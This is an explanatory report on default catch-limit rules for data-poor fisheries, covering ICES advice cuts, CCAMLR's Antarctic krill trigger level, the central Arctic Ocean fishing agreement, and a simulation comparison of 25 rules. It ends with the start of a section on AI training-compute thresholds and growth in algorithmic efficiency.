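ICES also normally applies the cut only if it has not done so within the last three years. It last cut the Celtic Seas sprat advice in 2021, so it left the figure unchanged for 2024 and 2025, according to ICES's *Herring Assessment Working Group for the Area South of 62°N (HAWG)* (2025). The cut was due for herring in the western English Channel and Bristol Channel, another landings-only stock, and the advice for 2026 and 2027 fell to 154 tonnes.

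ICES applies the cut a little less strictly than the table suggests. Amorim and colleagues list 42 cases from 2022 and 2023 involving category 5 and 6 stocks. ICES applied the cut in 18 of them, skipped it in five because of a recent cut, and skipped it in 12 because the advice was already zero. Five entries record no decision. Experts exempted the other two, both undulate ray stocks, one because fishing effort had fallen while catches rose and the other because boats were taking a small share of the stock.

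#### A cut that takes no account of the stock

ICES had described this approach as precautionary for about a decade before anyone tested it in simulations. When WKLIFE tested it in 2023 on the same 29 simulated stocks, the catch fell towards zero over the decades while many stocks recovered. For other stocks, the first cuts came too slowly, and some still had a more than 50% chance of being below Blim. Amaro and colleagues state that the approach does not meet the 5% criterion.

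The two invented stocks with identical landings show both kinds of failure. Suppose managers start from the ten-year average of 680 tonnes and make the first cut after three years. The small stock runs out of fish in the fifth year. If they make the first cut immediately, the small stock survives but shrinks for fifteen years, to about 12% of its unfished size, before it starts to recover. The large stock gets the same series of cuts, although it could supply several thousand tonnes a year. The interval between cuts is a particular worry for sprat, because a short-lived stock can change greatly in that time.

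#### The proposed replacement

Amaro and colleagues describe a possible successor that uses catches and fish lengths but no survey. If catches are rising and the fish aren't getting smaller, the stock is probably growing. The rule works as follows:

1. Start no higher than the 40th percentile of past catches.
2. Every two years, classify the recent trends in catch and in average length as rising, stable or falling.
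3. If either trend is falling, cut the advice by 20%. If neither is falling and at least one is rising, raise it by 10%. If both are stable, leave it alone.
4. Ignore the trends if the average length is more than 10% from the reference length. Raise the advice by 10% if the fish are longer than that, and cut it by 20% if they are shorter.

In simulations, the long-term risk was around 5% for most stocks that started above half of BMSY. It was higher for more depleted stocks, but the new rule generally reduced the risk at least as well as the current cuts, and did so sooner and by more for turbot and herring. Unlike the current approach, the new rule can also raise the catch, so fishers would have a reason to help collect length data.

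The catch trend has the same flaw as the catch-only models, because each cut in the limit counts as evidence of a shrinking stock. The rule could then keep cutting the limit until the fish are more than 10% longer than the reference length, when the fourth step takes over. One inaccurate sample can also reverse the trend, because the slope of a line through three yearly values depends only on the first and last. Using five years reduced this risk in simulations but also reduced long-term catches.

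When workshop participants tried the rule on real data from a few stocks, it lowered the recommended catch for most of those stocks. Some of the length samples came from only part of the stock's area or only some of the fishing gears. The participants agreed that the current approach needs replacing, but they were reluctant to adopt the new rule without outside review. They expected no new method before the 2027 advice season.

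## Antarctic krill and the central Arctic Ocean: defaults agreed between states

No single government can set a catch limit for everyone on the high seas, so the states that fish there have to agree on one. How well a default rule holds up therefore depends on how those states make decisions, as well as on the formula used to set the limit. States agreed to cap the Antarctic krill catch at a level based on past catches, and to allow no commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean until there are rules to manage it.

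The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing around Antarctica. Its members, 26 states and the European Union, adopt rules by consensus, so any member can block one. Its largest fishery by weight is for krill, a small crustacean that penguins, seals and whales eat. Almost all the catch comes from the southwest Atlantic, which CCAMLR calls Area 48. The krill limits there apply to four subareas, 48.1 to 48.4.

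### Two limits for one fishery

CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) sets two catch limits for the four subareas together. The higher limit is 5.61 million tonnes a season, but boats may take only 620,000 tonnes, the "trigger level", until CCAMLR has divided the higher limit among smaller areas. Members have never agreed on how to divide it, so the trigger level is the limit that applies in practice.

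Unlike most stocks in the earlier sections, krill has a survey-based estimate of biomass. *The fishery for Antarctic krill*, by Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues, puts the amount in the southwest Atlantic at about 60 million tonnes. The trigger level is about 1% of that and the higher limit about 9%. But nobody has established how much krill the boats can take from one stretch of coast in one season without leaving too little for the animals that feed there.

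This worry goes back to the first limit, in 1991. CCAMLR used a population model to cap the catch at 1.5 million tonnes, but members did not want the fleet to take all of it from a small part of the region. They agreed that if the catch passed 620,000 tonnes, each subarea would need its own limit. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) describes what happened to the two numbers afterwards.

| Measure | Higher limit (million tonnes) | Role of the 620,000 tonnes |
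|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.5 | Above it, each subarea needs a limit |
| 2000 | 4.0 | Above it, units smaller than subareas need limits |
| 2007 | 3.47 | A cap until CCAMLR divides the higher limit |
| 2024 | 5.61 | The same |

The higher limit has almost quadrupled as surveys and models changed, while the trigger level has stayed the same. The trigger level is the sum of the highest catch boats had ever taken in each subarea. Trathan and colleagues, one of whom works for the conservation group WWF, write that it has little scientific basis. CCAMLR acknowledged in 2025 that the trigger level is not linked to an assessment of krill biomass.

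The sum of the areas' record catches is higher than any single season's total catch if the records come from different years. From 2000 to 2024, the highest catches were 164,641 tonnes off the Antarctic Peninsula, 209,754 around the South Orkney Islands and 156,920 around South Georgia. These add up to 531,315 tonnes, but the fleet never took more than 498,350 in one season in that period. Including 2025 would raise the sum to 776,816. It helps that CCAMLR fixed the number, because if members recalculated it every year, the fleet could raise its own limit by breaking records.

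For a long time the cap did not limit anyone's catch. Catches fell sharply when the Soviet fleet left in the early 1990s, and they stayed below a quarter of the trigger level from 2000 to 2009. CCAMLR endorsed a map of small management units in 2002, but its 2020 stock report still recorded no agreement on how to share the catch among them. Members had little reason to settle a difficult argument about a limit that no fleet was close to reaching.

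### Spreading the trigger level

In 2009 CCAMLR added a second rule, *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2009)*, which spread the trigger level over the subareas. Its stated aim was to keep fishing from disproportionately affecting predators, especially those that live on land. The shares add up to 130% of the trigger level so that boats could follow the krill from year to year, but the total could not exceed 620,000 tonnes.

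| Subarea | Maximum share | Maximum catch (tonnes) | 2024 catch | 2025 catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1, Antarctic Peninsula | 25% | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| 48.2, South Orkney Islands | 45% | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| 48.3, South Georgia | 45% | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| 48.4, South Sandwich Islands | 15% | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All four subareas | | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

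(Seasons run from December to November, so the 2025 season began in December 2024.)

The Peninsula's share of the cap began to limit catches long before the overall cap did. From 2013 to 2024, catches there stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes a year, while the catch in all of Area 48 more than doubled.

Unlike the trigger level, the shares had an end date. Members first adopted them for two years and renewed them for up to five years at a time, but from 2021 they agreed only to one-year renewals, according to the history attached to CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2023)*.

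### How the shares lapsed

By then members were negotiating over a replacement. Since 2019 scientists had been working on a new system with a krill stock assessment, regular biomass updates, and a risk assessment to decide where and when boats should fish. In 2022 CCAMLR's Scientific Committee accepted that a catch limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula subarea was based on the best available science. That is more than the trigger level for all four subareas together. Members could not agree on how to apply the new limit.

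Argentina and Chile had meanwhile proposed a marine protected area for the same waters. At a symposium in South Korea in July 2024, scientists and officials tried to combine the two plans. At that autumn's meeting, most members could accept the outline of a deal. They would renew the shares for a year while they prepared, then run a three-year trial with higher catch limits. The limits would rise only if members also agreed on the protected area.

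China supported a trial but saw no reason to tie it to a protected area. Russia called the link scientifically and legally unjustified. After the deal failed, the chair proposed renewing only the shares for one more year. There was no consensus on that either, so the shares expired.

*China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) blames both countries for blocking the renewal. Australia and the United States later blamed one unnamed member. China replied that nobody had asked for the shares to expire and that the text that set them made them lapse without an agreement. This is correct, but it also means a member could end the shares just by withholding consent. Even ARK, an association of krill fishing companies, told the meeting that the lapse was a step in the wrong direction, according to CCAMLR's record.

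### Two seasons that ended in August

Trathan and colleagues projected from the trend since 2012 that catches would reach the trigger level within six years, and perhaps sooner without the shares. Catches reached it in one season, and CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, the first time it had done so because of the trigger level. Boats had exceeded that level by about 4,900 tonnes, less than two days' fishing at July's pace.

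About 58% of the catch came from the Peninsula subarea, where boats caught more than double the amount of the year before. Monthly figures suggest that the catch there reached the old 155,000-tonne ceiling in May. Boats caught more than 250,000 tonnes in the subarea from May to July. Chile reported that its industry had left voluntarily at 155,000 tonnes. Some members complained that ARK had not kept its promise to spread its catch in line with the old shares.

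At the autumn 2025 meeting, Norway proposed an interim rule for the next two seasons, and the United States offered a resolution recording the points on which members seemed close to agreement. Several of the draft proposals would have raised the Peninsula's limit, spread it over smaller units and seasons, and kept the old shares elsewhere. Members disagreed mainly about raising the trigger level and closing some areas to fishing, and neither Norway's rule nor the US resolution passed. Many members would have accepted the old shares again, but China rejected them as outdated.

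The 2026 season therefore ran under the same rule, and the fishery again closed early. Fish Focus' *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* (2026) reports that it closed on 12 August, after only about 11 vessels had caught the full 620,000 tonnes.

At CCAMLR's meeting of 19 to 30 October 2026, Norway's proposal for higher catches failed, and China and Russia again blocked the protected area, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. Members also failed to agree on how to spread the catch. Russia's state fisheries institute confirmed in Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ* that boats may again take the 620,000 tonnes from anywhere in the four subareas in the 2026/27 season. Some members will keep negotiating over the protected area between meetings.

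### What the two sides want

Most members hold that the trigger level alone is not precautionary, citing the Scientific Committee's advice that the catch is too concentrated. China answers that fishing always concentrates where the animals are and that nobody has shown any harm from the 2025 season. Russia wants scientists to develop criteria for judging the effect on predators before CCAMLR restricts where boats can fish. It adds that even the 5.61 million tonne limit is precautionary.

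China and Russia have a point about the size of the catch. The 359,266 tonnes caught in the Peninsula subarea in 2025 was little more than half of the 668,101 tonnes that the Scientific Committee had accepted for the subarea. But most members understood the higher figure to depend on spreading the catch across areas and seasons, which did not happen in 2025.

The lack of observed harm is weak evidence that fishing is harmless, because CCAMLR may be unable to detect harm. Its monitoring programme covers some seals, penguins and other seabirds at a limited number of sites, and no whales. Trathan and colleagues report that CCAMLR recognised as early as 2003 that the programme was unlikely to separate the effects of fishing from those of a changing environment. Poor monitoring favours the fleet if members must prove damage before they can restrict fishing, but works against it if they must have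 good monitoring before they can raise the cap.

The second position has kept the trigger level in place. Chile opposes any increase without the protected area. The EU, Australia and South Korea also want better monitoring and an agreed spread of catches first. Australia counted the unchanged cap as a success for CCAMLR, though it regretted the loss of the shares.

Norway, whose boats took 52% of the 2025 catch, wants both a higher cap and a protected area. China, with 37%, wants the new catch limits without having to accept the protected area at the same time. Russia caught no krill that year, but its fisheries institute objects that the combined plan would push boats out of the best grounds in the best months, January to April. The companies have a similar worry, and ARK calculated in 2024 that boats would catch only about half of the Peninsula's new limit under the main version of the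 plan.

Pressure to raise the cap is likely to grow. China expanded its fleet from four to five super trawlers in 2025, and the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine announced another vessel for 2026, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). All vessels compete for the same 620,000 tonnes, so each new one shortens the season, and a company that holds back leaves krill for its rivals.

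### The central Arctic Ocean

States agreed on a default for the central Arctic Ocean before any fishery existed there. The area is high seas surrounded by the waters of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States. Year-round ice used to make fishing impossible, but the ice is now retreating. In 2015 the five coastal states declared that they wanted to prevent unregulated fishing in the area. In 2018 they signed a treaty with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU, with Denmark signing for Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The treaty required ratification by all ten signatories and entered into force on 25 June 2021.

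Summaries often call the treaty a ban on commercial fishing. The text, in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, is slightly narrower. Each party may let its vessels fish commercially only under rules from a regional fisheries organisation that meets international standards, or under interim rules that the parties adopt together. The parties can open the area themselves in these steps:

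1. They run a joint research programme, share the data, and hold scientific meetings at least every two years.
2. They consider whether the abundance, distribution and migration of the fish would support a sustainable fishery, and what fishing would do to the ecosystem.
3. On that basis, they decide whether to start negotiating a new fisheries organisation.
4. Once negotiations have begun and the parties have agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they can adopt interim rules for commercial fishing.

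Every substantive decision requires consensus, and any party can declare a question substantive.

The treaty sets separate conditions for exploratory fishing, which tests whether a commercial fishery would be feasible and sustainable. A party must base any such fishing on sound research, limit its duration and scale, let the other parties comment on its plans beforehand, monitor the boats and report the results. The treaty gave the parties three years to write the detailed rules. Without exploratory fishing, a closure could last indefinitely for lack of the data needed to lift it. The conditions make it harder for a party to run a commercial fishery and call it research.

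According to the treaty's preamble, the parties thought that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable soon, so creating a full fisheries organisation would be premature, but they wanted to stop unregulated fishing before it started. None of the ten had a fleet there to protect, and none had to be outvoted or bought off. Countries that might want to fish there later kept a way to do so, as well as their existing rights to marine research.

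The treaty has two gaps. It binds only its parties, although they promise to take lawful steps to deter other countries' vessels from undermining it. Also, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area. The treaty's wording appears to allow commercial fishing in that part under suitable rules from the commission, without a decision by all ten parties.

### What ends each default

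| | Krill trigger level | Krill subarea shares | Central Arctic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended end | Agreed shares for smaller areas | A better way to spread the catch | Evidence of a sustainable fishery, then agreed rules |
| If members cannot agree | It stays | They expired | It stays, at least until 2037 |
| Who can end it | All members together | Any member, by refusing renewal | All parties together, or any one party from 2037 |

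The same commission set the trigger level and the shares under the same consensus rule, but only the shares had an expiry date, so deadlock ended them and left the trigger level in place. States that want tighter rules can block a higher cap indefinitely, while states that want to fish more freely could remove the shares by refusing to renew them.

The Arctic closure combines both arrangements. Its first term is 16 years, to June 2037, and it then continues for five years at a time unless any party objects. Until 2037, a state that wants to fish has to convince nine others. From 2037, it could end the treaty by objecting, without producing any evidence, although other obligations under international fisheries law would remain. A party can also leave earlier with six months' notice, but the treaty would still bind the others.

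When CCAMLR members fail to agree on a catch limit and there is no clear default, they can end up disputing whether fishing is allowed, as they have over toothfish around South Georgia, in the same Area 48. Russia has blocked a limit there since the 2021/22 season, arguing that the fishery takes too many immature fish. Most members consider the proposed limits scientifically sound. Boats kept fishing in 2022, 2023 and 2024 without a CCAMLR limit. The UK maintains that members have never agreed that this was illegal, while Russia's fisheries institute describes the fishery as closed.

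#### Who has to produce the evidence

Before the Arctic treaty, states that wanted to limit fishing in most of that area would have had to negotiate the limits, perhaps after boats had arrived. Under the treaty, states that want to fish have to help show that the stocks can support it, which gives them a reason to pay for research. The joint programme also commits the other parties to this research, including any that would be happy for the area to stay closed.

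The krill cap gave fleets much less reason to do this while it was far above their catches. Some have since helped, including ARK, which supports krill surveys in two of the subareas. But Trathan and colleagues note that some fishing nations have monitored nothing beyond the krill itself, and argue that all should be required to contribute to research on penguins and whales.

Evidence may still not be enough to end a default. Members did not adopt the 668,101-tonne limit even though their scientific committee had accepted it. In 2024 they also failed to update two krill limits off East Antarctica as the committee had recommended. The Arctic parties could face the same problem, because the treaty sets no threshold at which they must open the fishery, and a party opposed to opening it can always ask for another survey.

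WWF wants CCAMLR to halt krill fishing until members agree on a new management system, according to Baird Maritime's *WWF calls for moratorium on Antarctic krill fishing*. That would put the burden of proof on the fishing nations, as in the Arctic. But CCAMLR could adopt a moratorium only by consensus, so Norway and China, whose boats took 89% of the krill in 2025, would have to consent.

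## A simulation test of 25 ways to set a catch limit

Managers can't run the same stock twice, so they can't use a real fishery to find out which default rule works best. Widow rockfish shrank under quotas that were too high, but nobody can go back to 1989 and try a lower quota. Simulated stocks can be rerun under different rules. Carruthers and colleagues created thousands of them and tried 25 rules on each.

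### How the test worked

They used management strategy evaluation, the method that Fischer's group used to tune the ICES rules. Each run went as follows:

1. Create a stock and fish it for 50 years. Fishing effort always rises for the first 25 years, and after that it can do anything from falling sharply to rising steeply.
2. Give a rule the data it needs, with errors added, and use it to set a catch limit.
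3. Let the boats catch exactly that amount. Update the limit every three years for 30 years, or for 50 years in the case of rockfish, which have a generation time of 25 years.
4. Return to the end of the first 50 years and repeat with the next rule, keeping the same history and the same future sequence of good and bad years for young fish.

Because of the last step, differences between rules come from the rules themselves and not from luck.

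The six species were mackerel, butterfish, snapper, porgy, sole and rockfish, each modelled on a real stock. Natural mortality ranged from 0.04 a year for rockfish, the longest-lived, to 0.9 for butterfish, the shortest-lived. Each rule was run 10,000 times for each species, for a total of 1.5 million projections.

| Group | Rules | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In US use | Median catch of the last 3 years, median of the last 10, third-highest of the last 10 | 3 |
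| In US use | DB-SRA and DCAC with an assumed depletion of 40%, each with three sizes of buffer | 6 |
| Alternative | Average catch, halved or doubled when depletion is low or high | 2 |
| Alternative | DB-SRA and DCAC with a fresh depletion estimate at each update | 4 |
| Alternative | Estimated biomass times an estimate of FMSY | 6 |
| Reference | A simple stock assessment fitted to catch and fishing effort | 2 |
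| Reference | The latest catch, or the latest fishing effort, held constant | 2 |

(DB-SRA reconstructs a stock's history from its catches, while DCAC corrects the average catch for the one-off gain from shrinking the stock.)

### Errors and scores

Wilberg, Miller and Wiedenmann ran an earlier test for the Mid-Atlantic council in 2011. *Review of Wilberg et al* found much useful information in the test but also weaknesses that limited the firm conclusions it could support. According to Carruthers and colleagues, critics objected to the narrow range of life histories and to how the test handled errors. The new test therefore covered more kinds of fish and drew the errors in most inputs from continuous distributions.

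Some errors were biases that stayed the same throughout a run. Estimates of current biomass and depletion also had noise that changed from year to year. For these two inputs, the standard deviation of the bias was as large as the true value. Under the study's formula, that bias alone makes the estimate less than half the true value in about a third of runs and more than double it in about a tenth. For natural mortality (M), the standard deviation was half the true value. In their appendix, Carruthers and colleagues cite MacCall's advice not to assume a smaller standard deviation for a data-poor stock without further evidence.

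The biases average out to zero, but they are lopsided. The biomass estimate was too low in about two thirds of runs, and the median estimate was about 30% below the true value. Rules that used these estimates were therefore somewhat more cautious, which probably makes them look a little safer than they would with evenly balanced errors.

Carruthers and colleagues scored each rule on three measures:

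- **Overfishing:** the share of projected years in which the fishing rate was above FMSY.
- **Biomass:** the average biomass over the projection, as a percentage of BMSY.
- **Late yield:** the catch in the last five years, as a percentage of what the best constant fishing rate would have produced in those years. They chose that rate with perfect knowledge of how many young fish each future year would bring.

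They counted only the last five years because a rule that strips a stock bare can produce a large total catch along the way.

### Starting with a heavily reduced stock

The table shows results for the mackerel runs that started below half of BMSY, about 1,700 of the 10,000. All figures are percentages.

| Rule | Overfishing | Biomass | Late yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-highest catch of the last 10 years | 93 | 10 | 8 |
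| Current catch held constant | 82 | 22 | 18 |
| DB-SRA with updated depletion (25th percentile) | 13 | 67 | 64 |
| Half of M times estimated biomass, with a 25% buffer | 27 | 64 | 64 |

The South Atlantic council's third-highest-catch rule did worse than freezing the catch. It left 92% of these mackerel stocks below 10% of BMSY, compared with 14% for the updated DB-SRA and 17% for the rule based on estimated biomass. Boats also caught about eight times as much fish in the final years under those two rules, because more fish remained.

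*Trade-offs for data-limited fisheries when using harvest strategies based on catch-only models* (Walsh, Minto and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that about half of US catch limits were based on catch data alone.

Even the better rules often failed to rebuild mackerel. More than a third of the stocks that started below half of BMSY were still below that level at the end.

The stock assessment that Carruthers and colleagues included for comparison was not clearly better. With a 25% buffer, it led to overfishing in 20% of years and a late yield of only 38%, even though it was given perfect information about growth and natural mortality. But it assumed that a given amount of fishing effort always catches the same share of the stock, whereas the simulated fleets could become more efficient.

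Reviewers sometimes reject a stock assessment because each new year of data revises its earlier estimates in the same direction. Managers may then need a default rule even though the stock has plenty of data. *Data-rich but model-resistant* (2022) uses simulations of this situation, with missing catches and changing natural mortality, to compare 13 data-limited methods with an adjusted assessment.

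Butterfish were an exception. Under the three-year median, those that started below half of BMSY averaged 103% of BMSY over the projection. Butterfish numbers can easily double or halve without any fishing, so the choice of rule matters less for them.

### Where static rules do well

The results change when the stock starts out larger. This table gives the percentage of years with overfishing for mackerel, by biomass at the start of the projection.

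| Rule | Below 50% of BMSY | 50–100% | 100–150% | Above 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median catch of the last 3 years | 82 | 56 | 26 | 9 |
| DCAC with 40% assumed and the largest buffer | 69 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DB-SRA with updated depletion (25th percentile) | 13 | 22 | 26 | 25 |
| Half of M times estimated biomass, with a 25% buffer | 27 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

For mackerel that started at 100 to 150% of BMSY, the static DCAC rule almost never caused overfishing. Biomass averaged 181% of BMSY, but the late yield was only 37%. A static rule can therefore be safe for a healthy stock but leave a lot of fish uncaught.

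The three-year median gave a late yield of 65% from the same starting range, and biomass averaged 130% of BMSY. These averages combine stocks that grew with stocks that collapsed. About 16% of the runs ended below 10% of BMSY, even though every stock had started at or above BMSY. Under the static DB-SRA and DCAC rules, fewer than 2% of runs ended that low.

The updated DB-SRA was riskier with larger starting stocks. If the depletion estimate was too high, the rule could set a limit far above MSY, and boats would then run down a healthy stock. When stocks started above 150% of BMSY, the ten-year median catch led to overfishing in 6% of years, compared with 25% for the updated DB-SRA, and its late yield was 66% instead of 50%. Carruthers and colleagues suggested capping the limit at the estimated MSY.

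They concluded that rules based on past catch perform comparably to the others if managers can establish that the stock is above BMSY, which is hard to do for a stock that nobody has assessed. A 2013 test by John Wiedenmann and others had a similar result for rules that multiply past catch by a factor for the stock's condition, such as the 1998 formula. Walsh and colleagues summarized these rules as conservative but with a high risk of overfishing when someone overestimated the stock's condition.

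### A fixed catch takes a growing share

Carruthers and colleagues say the catch-based rules did poorly mainly because they lacked feedback. Recent catches were often already above the sustainable level, so a limit based on them continued the overfishing. As the stock shrank, the same tonnage became a larger share of it.

Recalculating the three-year median adds no feedback because the simulated boats catch exactly what the limit allows. For mackerel, the rule had the same rounded scores as holding the current catch constant.

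Suppose the invented stock from the first section, with a B0 of 100,000 tonnes and an FMSY of 0.2, is down to 20,000 tonnes. Its surplus at that size is 6,400 tonnes a year, and past catches averaged 10,000. The table shows its biomass under three rules, which set the catch at the past average, at 25% below that average as a buffer, and at 20% of current biomass.

| Start of year | Fixed catch of 10,000 tonnes | Fixed catch of 7,500 tonnes | 20% of biomass |
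|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 16,400 | 18,900 | 22,400 |
| 3 | 11,900 | 17,500 | 24,900 |
| 4 | 6,100 | 15,800 | 27,400 |
| 6 | 0 | 10,900 | 32,300 |
| 8 | 0 | 2,400 | 36,700 |

A catch of 10,000 tonnes is half of the stock in the first year and 84% of it in the third, and the fish run out in the fourth. The 25% buffer lowers the first-year share to 37.5%, but the share still rises every year because the catch doesn't fall with the stock, and the fish run out in the eighth year.

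A larger buffer can stop the decline, but the right buffer depends on the size of the stock, which the manager doesn't know. With a 40% buffer, the catch is 6,000 tonnes, slightly less than the surplus, and the stock slowly grows. But a bad year that reduced the stock by 9% would push the surplus below 6,000 tonnes and start the decline again. If the stock were at 70,000 tonnes, the same limit would be less than half of its OFL.

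#### Limiting effort instead of tonnage

Comparing the two simplest reference rules isolates this effect. Neither uses new information, but constant effort takes a constant share of the stock, while constant catch takes a constant tonnage. For mackerel that started at 50 to 100% of BMSY, constant effort led to overfishing in 67% of years, compared with 56% under constant catch. But only 8% of those stocks ended below 10% of BMSY under constant effort, compared with 38% under constant catch, and the late yield was 76% instead of 51%. Excluding butterfish, constant catch drove 38 to 41% of stocks below 10% of BMSY, and constant effort drove 3 to 8% below it.

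The comparison somewhat overstates how well effort limits work, because the simulated boats stopped becoming more efficient once the rule took effect. Real crews buy better equipment and learn where the fish are, so they tend to catch a growing share of the stock in the same number of days at sea.

Walsh and colleagues found the same contrast in a separate test. They simulated five species, including sardine, skipjack tuna and a rockfish, with 600 runs for each of ten combinations of species and fishing history. They estimated the condition of each stock by combining three catch-only models, then set a limit on either catch or fishing effort and left it unchanged for up to 20 years. Both versions aimed for half the value at MSY, with further cuts if the stock seemed to be below 40% of B0.

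The figures below give the results after 20 years for the fishing history in which boats respond to the abundance of fish. "No new rule" means that boats keep responding this way.

| | Catch limit | Effort limit | No new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stocks at or above BMSY | 52% | 53% | 22% |
| Biomass that 90% of stocks exceeded, as a share of BMSY | 6% | 36% | 25% |
| Average catch, relative to fishing at FMSY | 64% | 80% | 90% |

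The effort limit and the catch limit brought almost the same share of stocks to BMSY, but under the catch limit the worst tenth of stocks ended up in a worse state than with no new rule. The catch-only models usually overestimated stock size, in this scenario by a median of 97%. A catch limit that is too high takes a larger share of the stock each year, while an effort limit that is too high still takes a fixed share.

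Walsh and colleagues held the limits constant for 20 years in the simulation because catch data provide little new information about a stock once managers restrict catches. They don't recommend leaving any limit unchanged for that long.

### A larger buffer or feedback

Carruthers and colleagues tested several buffers on the same rules, so readers can compare the effect of a buffer with the effect of feedback. The table again shows percentages for mackerel that started below half of BMSY.

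| Rule | Share of the calculated limit allowed | Overfishing | Biomass | Late yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-SRA with 40% assumed | 91.3 | 83 | 22 | 14 |
| DB-SRA with 40% assumed | 83.4 | 81 | 25 | 16 |
| DB-SRA with 40% assumed | 69.4 | 74 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.8 of M times estimated biomass | 100 | 45 | 48 | 64 |
| 0.8 of M times estimated biomass | 75 | 37 | 55 | 66 |
| 0.5 of M times estimated biomass | 100 | 34 | 58 | 65 |
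| 0.5 of M times estimated biomass | 75 | 27 | 64 | 64 |

Moving from the smallest to the largest buffer cuts the static limit by about a quarter but reduces the share of years with overfishing only from 83% to 74%. The least cautious of the four biomass rules has no buffer and uses the higher fishing rate, but it still causes much less overfishing than the most cautious static rule and gives more than three times the late yield.

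For long-lived fish, the difference in overfishing between static and biomass rules can disappear. With rockfish that started below half of BMSY, the most cautious static DB-SRA rule and the least cautious biomass rule both led to overfishing in 31% of years. But the static rule's late yield was 23%, compared with 67% for the biomass rule.

Buffers are still useful once a rule has feedback. Adding the 25% buffer to the lower fishing rate reduced overfishing from 34% to 27% of years and barely lowered late yield, because the larger stock made up for the smaller share caught.

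Carruthers and colleagues noted that their three static buffers were too similar to let heavily depleted stocks recover, so the test doesn't rule out that a much larger buffer would work. But as the invented stock shows, a buffer large enough for a depleted stock would give up much of the catch available from a healthy one.

Feedback also has to change the catch enough to prevent overfishing. One rule halved the average catch when biomass fell below 20% of B0. Even with a 25% buffer, it led to overfishing in 59% of years for the reduced mackerel stocks, because half of a very high catch can still be too much. DCAC led to overfishing in 78% of years because it doesn't suit badly depleted stocks, even with fresh depletion estimates.

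The test also casts doubt on buffers that managers set by choosing an acceptable chance of overfishing. With the updated DB-SRA rule set to a 25% chance, overfishing occurred in 13% of years for heavily reduced mackerel stocks and 26% of years for those at 100 to 150% of BMSY. With the rule set to 50%, those figures rose to 21% and 35%. Overfishing became less than twice as frequent when the chosen chance doubled, and its actual frequency rarely matched that chance.

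### How far to trust the result

The ranking depends on the sizes of the errors, which Carruthers and colleagues chose largely by judgement. They acknowledged that this is circular, because they had to assume how well managers know quantities that nobody knows for these stocks. If surveys are less accurate than they assumed, the advantage of feedback shrinks.

Consistently overestimating biomass or depletion greatly increased overfishing, while random year-to-year errors in the estimates had little effect on the results. For example, suppose managers of the invented stock at 20,000 tonnes aim to take 20% of the biomass, but their survey always reads 50% too high. Boats then take 30%, and the stock settles at 25,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. If the survey reads twice the true value, the stock keeps shrinking, but slowly. It still has about 11,900 tonnes after eight years, by which time the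 fixed catch of 7,500 tonnes would have wiped it out.

A later test, *Performance review of simple management procedures*, also found that rules using observations of absolute biomass or depletion performed best overall, across types of fish, data quality and levels of depletion. The rules it tested were most sensitive to bias in the catch data, which is a problem where boats discard fish or underreport their landings.

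The simulation also assumed perfect compliance. Its boats always tried to take the whole limit, even when few fish were left, and could remove up to 90% of the stock in a year. Real fishers often leave when fishing stops being profitable, so a static limit might cause fewer complete collapses than in the simulation. This is less likely to protect a species that fishers catch by accident while targeting another, because they will keep fishing after it becomes rare.

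Carruthers and colleagues couldn't simulate how experts would fill in the ORCS scoring table, so they tested its multipliers using the true depletion with errors added. They excluded Catch-MSY because it doesn't produce an OFL.

The most serious practical objection is that the best rules need an estimate of biomass or depletion. Carruthers and colleagues conceded that a stock with such an estimate would generally no longer count as data-poor. The test therefore supports collecting information about abundance as much as using any particular formula.

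That information doesn't always require a new survey. Carruthers and colleagues recommended looking first for unprocessed data, such as old records of fishing effort or surveys of other species that also caught the fish in question. Scientists can also tag fish and see what share the boats catch. If boats catch 10% of the tagged fish in a year and land 500 tonnes, the stock is about 5,000 tonnes, provided the tagged fish are as easy to catch as the rest and crews report the tags they find.

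*Performance review of simple management procedures* found that tuning a rule to a particular stock is often important, but may not be feasible where data and analysts are scarce. In *Generic management procedures for data-poor fisheries*, Geromont and Butterworth argue for simple off-the-shelf rules on similar grounds, since many unassessed stocks are worth too little to pay for their own scientific management.

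## AI training thresholds: what they do when effective compute is unknown

Laws and treaty proposals that set thresholds for AI training count raw operations, although what a model can do also depends on its algorithms and training data. Effective compute takes both into account. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If the base year is 2024 and efficiency triples every year, the same number of operations counts for more in 2025:

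- 2024: 10²⁵ FLOP × 1 = 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute
- 2025: 10²⁵ FLOP × 3 = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute

A threshold in raw FLOP lets through more capable models every year. How much more capable depends on a growth rate that researchers dispute.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains as a residual, the part of the rise in AI capabilities that growth in training compute does not explain, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

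The familiar figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months among models released from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The estimate covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, but not post-training, the later stages that improve its reasoning or make it a better assistant.

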